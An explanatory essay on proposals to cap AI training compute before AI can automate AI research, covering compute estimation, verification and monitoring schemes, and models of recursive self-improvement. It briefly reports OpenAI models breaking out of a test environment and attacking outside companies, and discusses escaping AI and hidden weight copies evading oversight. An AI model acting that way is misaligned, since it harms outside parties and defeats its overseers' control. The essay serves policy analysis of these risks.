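# Automated AI research as the threshold for an international ceiling on AI training compute

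## What is a compute ceiling, and what is automated AI research?

A compute ceiling is an agreed limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. In an international agreement, it would bind every country that joins and the companies in those countries. Automated AI research means AI systems doing AI research and development, from coming up with ideas and writing code to running experiments and interpreting the results. Several proposals for an international agreement would set the ceiling based on which models could automate AI research.

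### Counting training compute

A model learns through training, in which a computer runs enormous numbers of examples through a neural network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters) each time. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. AXRP's podcast episode *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024) explains a floating-point operation as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. Large training runs use more than 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros).

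A compute ceiling limits FLOP, which is sometimes confused with FLOPS, a measure of speed in operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two because regulatory proposals cite both, for instance 10^25 FLOP for one training run and 10^20 FLOPS for the capacity of a whole cluster of chips.

Developers often do not publish the total, so outsiders work it out. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a public database of AI models, gives the usual method:

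training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other, so utilisation in large runs is typically 30–50%. In Epoch AI's worked example, an image model from 2020 took roughly 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip (or 25 days on 100 chips). A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations per second. If utilisation was 30%, the total is 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3, or about 8 × 10^21 FLOP.

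Newer chips are much faster. Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second, so a thousand of them running at 40% utilisation would take 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

When a model's design is public, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations directly, because this avoids guessing the hardware's utilisation. Training a standard network takes six operations per parameter for each piece of data. Two are the multiplication and addition at each connection as the data passes forward, and the other four are used in working backwards through the network to calculate corrections to the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained in one pass through 1.7 trillion word fragments, therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP.

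The precision of such figures depends on what the developer discloses. When a developer reports the hardware, running time, number format and utilisation, Epoch AI treats the figure as unambiguous. When it has to rely on second-hand reports, as with OpenAI's GPT-4, its stated margin is a factor of about 31 in either direction. Most of that uncertainty comes from secrecy and would not affect an inspector with access to the records.

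### Why regulators reach for compute

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and people to put them together. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has them can copy them easily, whereas chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating compute mainly on this difference. A government can count chips, and it can keep a chip from a buyer far more easily than it can keep an idea from a rival. New chips also come from few places, because only a handful of companies can carry out the hardest steps of making them.

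Large clusters are also easy to notice. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the data centres serving OpenAI had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the computing power of one Amazon campus in Indiana at about 500,000 H100s. It also estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the computing power in operation, by the same estimate, so a regulator who monitored only those companies would miss most of it.

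*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would forbid groups of chips larger than sixteen H100s outside monitored sites. By its figures, sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would have to run continuously for about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

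A developer can also calculate training compute before training begins, whereas a test of dangerous abilities needs a model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that the measure is fairly hard to cheat, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under a limit will generally end up with a weaker model.

Compute is not a direct measure of danger. Sastry and colleagues warn that a specialised model could be dangerous despite using very little compute. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is less confident that training runs can be detected. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, described them as far easier to conceal than missile silos, with inputs that have many other uses.

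### Training, experiments and inference

A ceiling on training compute applies only to the final training run, which produces the model that a company releases or uses. Chips in a data centre also do two other kinds of work. Before the final run, researchers use experiment compute to train small trial models, generate artificial data, and build larger models that never leave the company. After it, chips are used for inference, which means running the finished model each time a user asks a question or an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks using software tools) takes a step.

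Final training runs account for the smaller part of spending on research compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that 9.6% of it went to the final runs of released models. The estimates for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3%. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs' share of actual operations is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending. These figures exclude inference, which used about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025, with research and development using the rest.

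The compute used in a model's final training run can be a misleading guide to the total used to develop it. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably used more to develop it, including experiments.

An AI system that does research has already been trained, so it uses inference compute to run and experiment compute to test its ideas. A ceiling on training compute limits neither of these. It can only restrict automated AI research by preventing anyone from training a model good enough to do it.

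Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Most of that computation goes into producing the attempts, which is inference, so an inspector would have to distinguish inference done for training from inference done for other purposes.

### Why a fixed ceiling permits better models every year

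Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation by improving the design of the network, the training procedure and the choice of data. This is called algorithmic progress. A well-known example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The gain came from the idea, since its inventors, as Sastry and colleagues point out, worked with about as much data and compute as others already had.

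Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in three years, so a developer could then train it without breaking a 10^24 FLOP ceiling that rules it out today.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own draft, and expect models trained at its compute limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any agreement takes effect. They would therefore restrict some AI research as well as training. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of ability with less compute than before. Under either proposal, how long a given ceiling lasts depends on how fast AI research advances, and AI systems now do part of that research.

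### What an AI research team does

There is no standard description of AI research work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts with the two main jobs at the leading companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and assemble data.

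Suppose someone on the team suspects that showing a model its hardest training examples last will produce a better model for the same compute. A scientist designs a test with two small models that differ only in the order of their training data. An engineer writes the code, starts both runs and fixes a few failures along the way. The reordered model does slightly better. The team then has to judge whether the difference is real, whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger, and whether finding out justifies the compute. Most ideas are dropped at this point, and the rest go into the next large training run.

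AI systems have taken over these steps unevenly, with engineering before ideas. AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected roughly this order. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Claude also runs experiments well when a person has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model. In May 2025 the best result averaged about 3 times the program's original speed, and by April 2026 it averaged about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed.

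People still have an advantage in judging which ideas and experiments are worth trying, a skill researchers often call research taste. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what to do next. Its best model's suggestion beat the human's choice 64% of the time, with another copy of Claude as the judge. This result makes the models look better than they are, since Anthropic picked those moments for the human's mistake. In 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

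*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a tougher test, run outside the companies. The researchers gave an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use per question plus computing power for experiments. The people who had written the unpublished papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested good hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and responded to criticism by adding caveats when they needed a new design. Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew an AI had written them, and developers have since released stronger models. But a second agent, built on a different company's model,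 failed on one of the questions in much the same ways.

Results differ in other fields. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of agents work on five areas of optimisation theory and physical science without giving them any scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced more drafts and proofs than the two researchers could review in months, and the researchers found no major scientific errors in the part they checked. Theory may suit agents better, because a proof or a calculation can settle whether a result is right, whereas finding out whether an idea in AI research is valuable often takes an expensive experiment.

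"Automated" therefore covers a wide range. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, use the word for any use of AI that speeds up AI research, and reserve "fully automated" for when AI systems run the entire process. The leading companies are well past the start of that range and are aiming for full automation. OpenAI aims to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

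### Recursive self-improvement

If AI systems can do AI research, they can help build better AI systems, which can do the research better still. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). He thought human survival depended on building it early.

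Good imagined a machine better than people at everything, but the loop requires only a machine that is good at designing AI, and it could be mediocre at much else. His argument also doesn't establish how fast the loop would run. Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later brought the term "recursive self-improvement" into wide use. Salvaggio doubts that the loop is close, because AI systems have improved most at tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and choosing a research direction is not such a task. Anthropic defines the term as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. In June 2026, it wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

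The proposal is to set the compute ceiling below the amount needed to train a model that could do a substantial part of this research. No company or country would then have a model that could take over building its own successors.

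## Why stop before AI can automate AI research, and not later?

A model that does AI research well is not itself a weapon. Governments could let companies build one, see what it does, and agree on a limit later if it causes trouble. The case against waiting is that by then the limit would be close to unenforceable. Two works from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make this case at length. Scher and colleagues, defending their draft treaty, answer the question "Why not wait and pause later?", and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, goes through the ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Put together, their argument has six premises:

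1. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips and running it takes a few, so governments can police training far more easily than use.
2. Once a model exists, no government can prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.
3. A model that does AI research turns inference into algorithmic progress, which lowers the compute needed to train the next dangerous model.
4. Restrictions on human researchers stop working once AI systems can do the research.
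5. Such a model looks less dangerous than a weapon, so the temptation to build it is strong.
6. Nobody can say in advance which model will cross the line, so the limit has to be conservative.

Barnett calls a model past that line "catastrophically dangerous". The term covers a model that could cause a catastrophe directly, one that could substantially help to develop such a model, and one that somebody could modify to do either. It would include even a system that writes excellent research code but could not hurt anyone by itself.

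### Training takes many chips and running takes few

Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but can then run on a few. Inspectors looking for a training run would therefore look for a large data centre with a power supply to match, while an illicit copy of the finished model may be on a single rack of equipment. Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to sixteen H100 chips unmonitored, and Barnett thinks it very likely that a dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

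Training is hard to police, though easier than the use of a model that has already been trained. A nuclear inspector can tell a power programme from a bomb programme by measuring how far a country has enriched its uranium. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace of what the chips had been computing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest a way round this, which is to put chips in groups of, say, 128 that exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. The slow connection could carry text to and from users, but not the far larger flow of data between chips that are training a model together. This would hinder secret training, but it would do little about a model already trained to do research, because the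 model could keep working inside its group of chips.

The comparison also leaves out scale. A few chips can run only a few copies of a model, while replacing the research staff of a large AI company would take many more copies, plus computing power for their experiments. An operation of that size is harder to hide. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* adds that if AI ability comes to depend on heavy computation each time a model runs, the first human-level models will have less impact and keeping model files secure will matter somewhat less.

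The same trend could weaken limits on training, because a developer could make up for a smaller training run by letting the model work longer on each problem. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) measured this tradeoff. On a set of hard science questions, models trained with 10^24 FLOP needed about 1.6 million tokens (word fragments) to match the score that models trained with 10^25 FLOP reached with about 111,000, a ratio of roughly 14. (The article gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25, but the token counts work out to 14.) The gains flattened out after a certain number of tokens, and the models with more training scored higher at every token budget, so training compute still limits what a model can do. Policing training does therefore differ from policing use, though the difference is larger for a single copy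 of a model than for a whole research workforce.

### Nobody can prove that a model is gone

A trained model is a file of parameters, or weights. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Training also normally leaves copies in many places, since developers run many instances of the model on different hardware and save snapshots along the way. Barnett argues that even tamper-proof records of these copies would not prove that all of them had been deleted, because somebody could recover the weights from secure hardware indirectly, through a side-channel attack. The developer would be in the best position to do this. A government that had deleted every copy would have no way to convince a rival, and a rival that suspected a hidden copy would have a reason to keep one too.

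Nuclear arms control offers little guidance here. Trained weights are files that can be copied, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, notes that their spread has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

One answer is to stop copies from leaving. Scher and Thiergart call it promising to confine a model to a data centre with very strong security and close monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes monitoring every copy of a model as difficult, but perhaps doable if developers can keep the weights safe from theft in a small number of places. The security would have to be in place before the training run finished, though. Barnett warns that weights may leave before surveillance begins, so a government can't wait for a dangerous model to appear before guarding it.

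States have sometimes accepted doubt about each other's compliance. An article in War on the Rocks describes the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, when seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. How many inspections to demand was a political judgement about how much uncertainty each government would tolerate. The two sides failed to agree on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. This is only one case, but it suggests that when compliance is hard to verify, an agreement can end up leaving out the activity that most needs checking.

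### A research model makes the next one cheaper to train

Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress has historically cut the compute needed to train a model of a given capability by a factor of 3 each year, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, and the chips and the length of the training run stay the same. Sixteen chips would be enough after just under six years at a factor of 3, or after about nineteen months at a factor of 60. A ceiling on training compute therefore cannot work for long by itself, which is why both MIRI works would restrict AI research as well as training.

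Anyone with a copy of a model that can do the research can get around the restriction by running it to keep looking for better methods. Each improvement they find lowers the amount of compute that inspectors have to watch for. Barnett singles out these models because they could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone.

It is uncertain how rapid this progress would be, and whether it would keep accelerating itself out of control is a separate question. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, considers it possible that full automation would only keep capabilities growing at their present rate. Even that would be a serious problem for a compute ceiling, because progress at the present rate makes the ceiling less effective over time, and the treaty would rely on research restrictions to nearly stop that progress. This part of the argument therefore requires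 much less than an intelligence explosion, but it does require that a small, hidden group of AI researchers could make useful discoveries with little computing power for experiments, which nobody has shown.

### Restrictions on people stop working

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the leading models. This makes a ban on certain kinds of research easier to verify. Inspectors could interview researchers, whistleblowers could come forward, and a government that moved its best people into a secret programme would risk somebody noticing their absence. If AI systems did the same work, there would be no employees to interview and no missing researchers to notice.

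Barnett's point needs little further argument if AI can do the research. It is weaker when automation is partial, because a secret project that still needs twenty people with good research taste has twenty potential informants.

Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of building AI systems that refuse to help break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems with a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for later ones. A government running a secret project would also have a strong reason to train the refusal out of its copy.

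### The temptation to build it

Barnett expects especially strong incentives to build models that automate AI research, because their danger may be less obvious than that of models with immediately harmful abilities. OpenAI has published a target date for automating AI research, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%, as Lermen (2026) reports.

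The danger may not be hard to see. Lermen also cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In July 2026, by IFP's count, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to pace that automation. Politicians and the public may well find a research assistant less alarming than a bioweapon designer. But the people building these systems see the danger, and the case for an early limit would be just as strong if everyone else did too.

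### Nobody knows where the line is

Developers cannot predict before training exactly what a model will be able to do. Even after training, according to Barnett, nobody knows how to measure whether it could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Governments might learn where the threshold was only after somebody had crossed it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares this to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. His advice, repeated in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is that slowing from 90 km/h to 50 is not enough and the driver has to stop the car.

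This kind of ignorance justifies a safety margin but doesn't determine how wide it should be. Taken alone, it would justify stopping at any level of ability, including levels that AI passed years ago without disaster. The better reason to err on the low side is that governments can raise a ceiling that turns out to be too low, but they cannot take back a dangerous model that somebody trained because the ceiling was too high.

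### What the argument rests on

The case for stopping before AI can automate AI research therefore rests mostly on two well-supported claims, that use is much harder to police than training and that nobody can verify that a model has been deleted. But these claims apply to any dangerous model, including one that can design pathogens but can't do AI research. The argument for setting the threshold at automated AI research in particular is that such a model would weaken the ceiling itself. This is plausible but mostly untested.

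Barnett places the development of a catastrophically dangerous model in a list of fifteen ways that governments could lose the option of restraint, and judges how reversible each would be:

| Reversibility | Ways to lose the option of restraint |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and heavier use of inference; development of catastrophically dangerous models; release of such models; release of AI that can survive and spread without human help |
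| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of newly made chips; training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Evasion of hardware monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states refusing international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

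In Barnett's analysis, eight of the other fourteen could directly lead to someone developing a dangerous model. Losing track of chips is one, since someone could use them for a forbidden training run. Once the model exists, it could be released, and research restrictions become harder to sustain. Barnett doubts that even extreme measures, such as disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the internet, would be sure to stop a model that got out and could survive without human help.

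These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and they fit poorly with the idea of a single last point at which control is practical. Algorithmic progress is in the worst category and has been under way for years, so governments have been losing some of their control all along. Automated research looks more like the point at which they would start losing it much faster.

### Could inspectors watch inference instead?

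If governments could reliably see what every important chip was running, they could let companies train a research model and then control its use. Engineers are already designing systems for this. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes devices that tap a data centre's network and record evidence of what the chips are doing. The operator keeps the evidence, which includes business secrets and customers' data. The inspector receives only a signed hash, a short code calculated from the evidence that no longer matches if anyone alters it. The inspector can later challenge particular records, and trusted machines then repeat the computation to check that it matches. A treaty could use such a system to allow only models on an approved list.

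*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related method of recording everything that passes between a cluster and the outside world. According to an even more optimistic article in Lawfare, the United States and China could already verify each other's compliance with an AI treaty without revealing their secrets.

These methods work on chips that inspectors know about. The *Fingerprinting* paper explicitly excludes undeclared chips, which are what a hidden copy would run on. To control inference everywhere, governments would have to find and register every cluster large enough to run one dangerous model, including clusters too small to be covered by Scher and colleagues' draft. Barnett suggests that if states stopped trusting the monitoring, they could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. That would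 also end the use of harmless models.

Scher and Thiergart found that most verification methods needed years of research and development before anyone could use them. A government that plans to rely on inference monitoring later would therefore have to start building it now, and the monitoring would also require nearly everything that a training limit requires.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours controls on use anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He proposes instead that a company that trains a significantly stronger model should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomes the idea, but in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026)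 he estimates that a wait of that length would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months. A waiting period also starts only when the model exists, so it could restrain a company with on-site inspectors but not somebody who had stolen a copy.

### Danger may come earlier, or much later

Other AI abilities might cause a catastrophe before AI can automate AI research. IFP points out that models available in 2026 can already design working viral genomes and beat human virologists at troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside companies. If the first catastrophe comes from abilities like these, a ceiling placed just below automated research would be too high to prevent it. Barnett's definition also covers models that are directly dangerous, so the ceiling would have to sit below whichever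 came first, those models or ones that can automate research. Automated research would then be one of several reasons for a low ceiling, and might not be the one that determines its level.

Stopping at this point could also prove too early. Training data could run short, or AI systems could keep improving at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, without getting much better at messier work. Automating AI research might then change little, and a ceiling set to prevent it would rule out years of harmless improvement. IFP would avoid this by making restrictions conditional. Governments would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and encourage companies to move people and computing power to safety work or useful applications if a threshold was exceeded. Under this plan, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

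A conditional plan depends on somebody noticing the threshold in time. Scher and colleagues argue that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear. If inspectors can detect the threshold only in a finished model, they must then guard that model for as long as anyone might have a copy.

### Giving up AI's help with alignment

Alignment research is the search for ways to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. If AI could do this research, stopping early might hold back the work that would make it safe to go further. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith wants people to try "extremely hard" to use AI labour on the problem. He thinks much of the field is ordinary experimental science, and that people have a good record of judging whether such science is sound. The conceptual part is harder to automate, because often the only way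 to check an argument is for people to think about it. But he expects automated experimental work to help a great deal with automating the conceptual part.

Some evidence suggests that the experimental part is within reach. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. A group of AI agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

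In August, Anthropic extended the work to ten known alignment failures. The AI agents' best methods reduced all ten and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one used to develop them. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse than the agents. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not improve their results.

Scher and colleagues accept that automating alignment research might work if a company had a detailed plan and was much more cautious than the field is now, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble. The first systems capable of the research may be too weak to quickly solve alignment for superhuman AI, and stronger systems would be more dangerous to build. The plan also requires the early systems either to be aligned already or to do useful work under safeguards while misaligned, and Scher and colleagues see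 little reason to be confident of either.

Handing AI research over to AI systems could go wrong even if the systems were not working against anyone. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that the handover could seem to go well at first, which could easily make people complacent, and that people are already poor at catching errors in what models produce. Lifland calls the companies' plans for the handover "nebulous" and thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slower progress.

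Much of this dispute depends on how capable the AI has to be. Scher and colleagues' draft would let people keep using existing models, and the Anthropic results came from models that already exist. The ceiling would rule out stronger systems that might handle problems without a ready-made score, but those systems would also be good at making AI more capable. Alignment research and capabilities research both involve designing experiments, training small models and working out why a result is odd, so it is hard to see how a ceiling could allow AI that is expert at the first without also allowing AI that is expert at the second.

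Anyone who thinks alignment requires near-expert AI has to accept that such models will exist, and must then rely on controlling their use. Experiments so far show that AI can fix well-defined failures in small models, but they are much weaker evidence that it could make a superhuman system safe.

### Medicine and growth

Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. A halt that postponed cures would also harm people, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo beneficial abilities.

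Stopping early would not give up all of AI's benefits. The draft would keep today's general models in use and make exceptions for AI built for one safe purpose, such as driving a car. IFP, which does not support a ban, also sees great value in spreading the use of existing AI. Delaying AI by a year may also delay medicine by less than a year because, as Anthropic points out, no amount of intelligence can remove the need to wait to see what a drug does over decades of use.

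The drawbacks of a halt also depend on how long it lasts. Scher and colleagues expect the halt they propose to continue until researchers know how to build superhuman AI safely, possibly for decades. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify that, whereas Amodei thinks developers can make the risk very small while continuing to build AI.

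## Would automated AI research lead to runaway improvement?

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Researchers have since modeled this process with equations, mostly borrowed from the economics of innovation, and only some of the models produce an explosion. Better AI speeds up progress by doing more research, but each improvement uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones. Whether improvement runs away depends on which effect is stronger.

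### The loop in numbers

Software efficiency doubles when algorithmic progress halves the training compute needed for the same result. In the simplest model of the loop, efficiency is proportional to cumulative research input (all the work put into improving the software) raised to a power, r. Doubling efficiency takes twice the total work if r is 1 and four times the total work if r is 0.5.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, in proportion to efficiency, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, and twice as many researchers are available to do it. So:

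length of a doubling = length of the previous doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

The two effects cancel out when r is exactly 1. If r is 1.25, each doubling takes about 1.74 times as much work as the last, and the doubled workforce finishes it in about 0.87 of the time. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and about 1.35 times as long. With a first doubling of six months, the difference soon becomes large:

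| r | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Gain in efficiency after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 6.0, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0, 3.4 | about 1,800 times |
| 1 | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 64 times |
| 0.7 | 6.0, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | about 14 times |

When r is 1.25, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into about 46 months, so efficiency would become infinite. There must be some limit to how efficient real software can get, and r has to fall as the software approaches it. The formula can therefore help predict whether the loop speeds up or slows down at the start, but it is a poor guide to where the loop ends.

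### Estimates of r

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They first compare the historical growth of research effort going into AI with how fast software improved as a result. If effort grows by 10% and efficiency by 12%, r is about 1.2. They then adjust for the compute that experiments need, which lowers r, and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous, which raises it. Their full formula also allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. This adjustment makes the doubling time change more gradually, but the loop still speeds up only if r is above 1.

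They conclude that software progress would probably (about 60%) accelerate after AI took over the research. This figure adds little to the range they assumed for r, because they spread the probability evenly between 0.4 and 3.6 on a logarithmic scale, and 58% of that scale lies above 1, the threshold for acceleration. They say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. An earlier paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) argued that r could be high enough for acceleration, but the two papers are not independent evidence because both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.

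The historical record is also hard to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind estimates of software progress could change those estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

Even if r is below 1, automation could cause a large burst of progress. Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that replaces every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They expect software progress to become 2 to 32 times faster at once, with a median of 8. At the historical rate of roughly a threefold gain a year, efficiency doubles about every eight months. If progress became 8 times faster and r were 0.7, the first doubling after automation would take one month, and each later one would take longer, until the eighth took as long as before automation. The first seven doublings would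 raise efficiency 128-fold in about 20 months, compared with more than four and a half years at the old pace.

In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, which hold compute constant, AI has about a 60% chance of making at least three years' worth of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of making at least ten years' worth. These results depend on how much more efficient software can become. Davidson and Houlden assume a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion, and call this a massive remaining uncertainty. By their account, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) doubt that runaway improvement would continue beyond a tenfold gain.

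### Researchers need experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a widely used formula for this by Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast the whole staff works, so "four times the labour" means the same people doing everything four times as fast. With the same chips, that gives 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times the pace. Doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the labour. The exponents are Greenblatt's guesses, and he also finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order. Doubling the pace would take 2.7 times the labour if labour's exponent were 0.7, or 10 times if it were 0.3.

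Speeding up AI progress as a whole takes more labour because, according to Greenblatt, about a third of it comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't make any larger. He estimates that doubling overall progress would require about 5.3 times the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates 4 to 9 times at first. She adds that faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, so the labour needed to sustain the doubled pace keeps growing, perhaps to 10 times after several months.

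In Greenblatt's formula, labour alone can raise the pace without limit. A million times the labour would give about 2,000 times the pace with no extra chips. But if labour is a poor substitute for compute, the pace has a limit, because at some point researchers have more good ideas than they can test. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input replaces another. It is 1 in Greenblatt's formula and lower when substitution is harder. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that even an elasticity of 0.7, the value found for labour and capital in American manufacturing, would be low enough to stall the loop.

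With an elasticity of 0.7 and Greenblatt's weights, four times the labour gives 1.9 times the pace, slightly less than Greenblatt's formula gives. A hundred times the labour gives 4.5 times the pace, compared with 12.6 under his formula, and no amount of labour gives more than about 6.4 times. So r would fall as the number of AI researchers grew, and a loop that accelerated at first would eventually slow.

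A factory may be a poor guide to a research laboratory. A limit of 6.4 would apply even to an unlimited staff of the best researchers alive, with all the time they wanted to plan each experiment. Such a staff could choose better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones. But some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and only a large experiment will show this.

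*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, a fixed stock of chips can run fewer of them every year.

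### Is the loop strong enough now?

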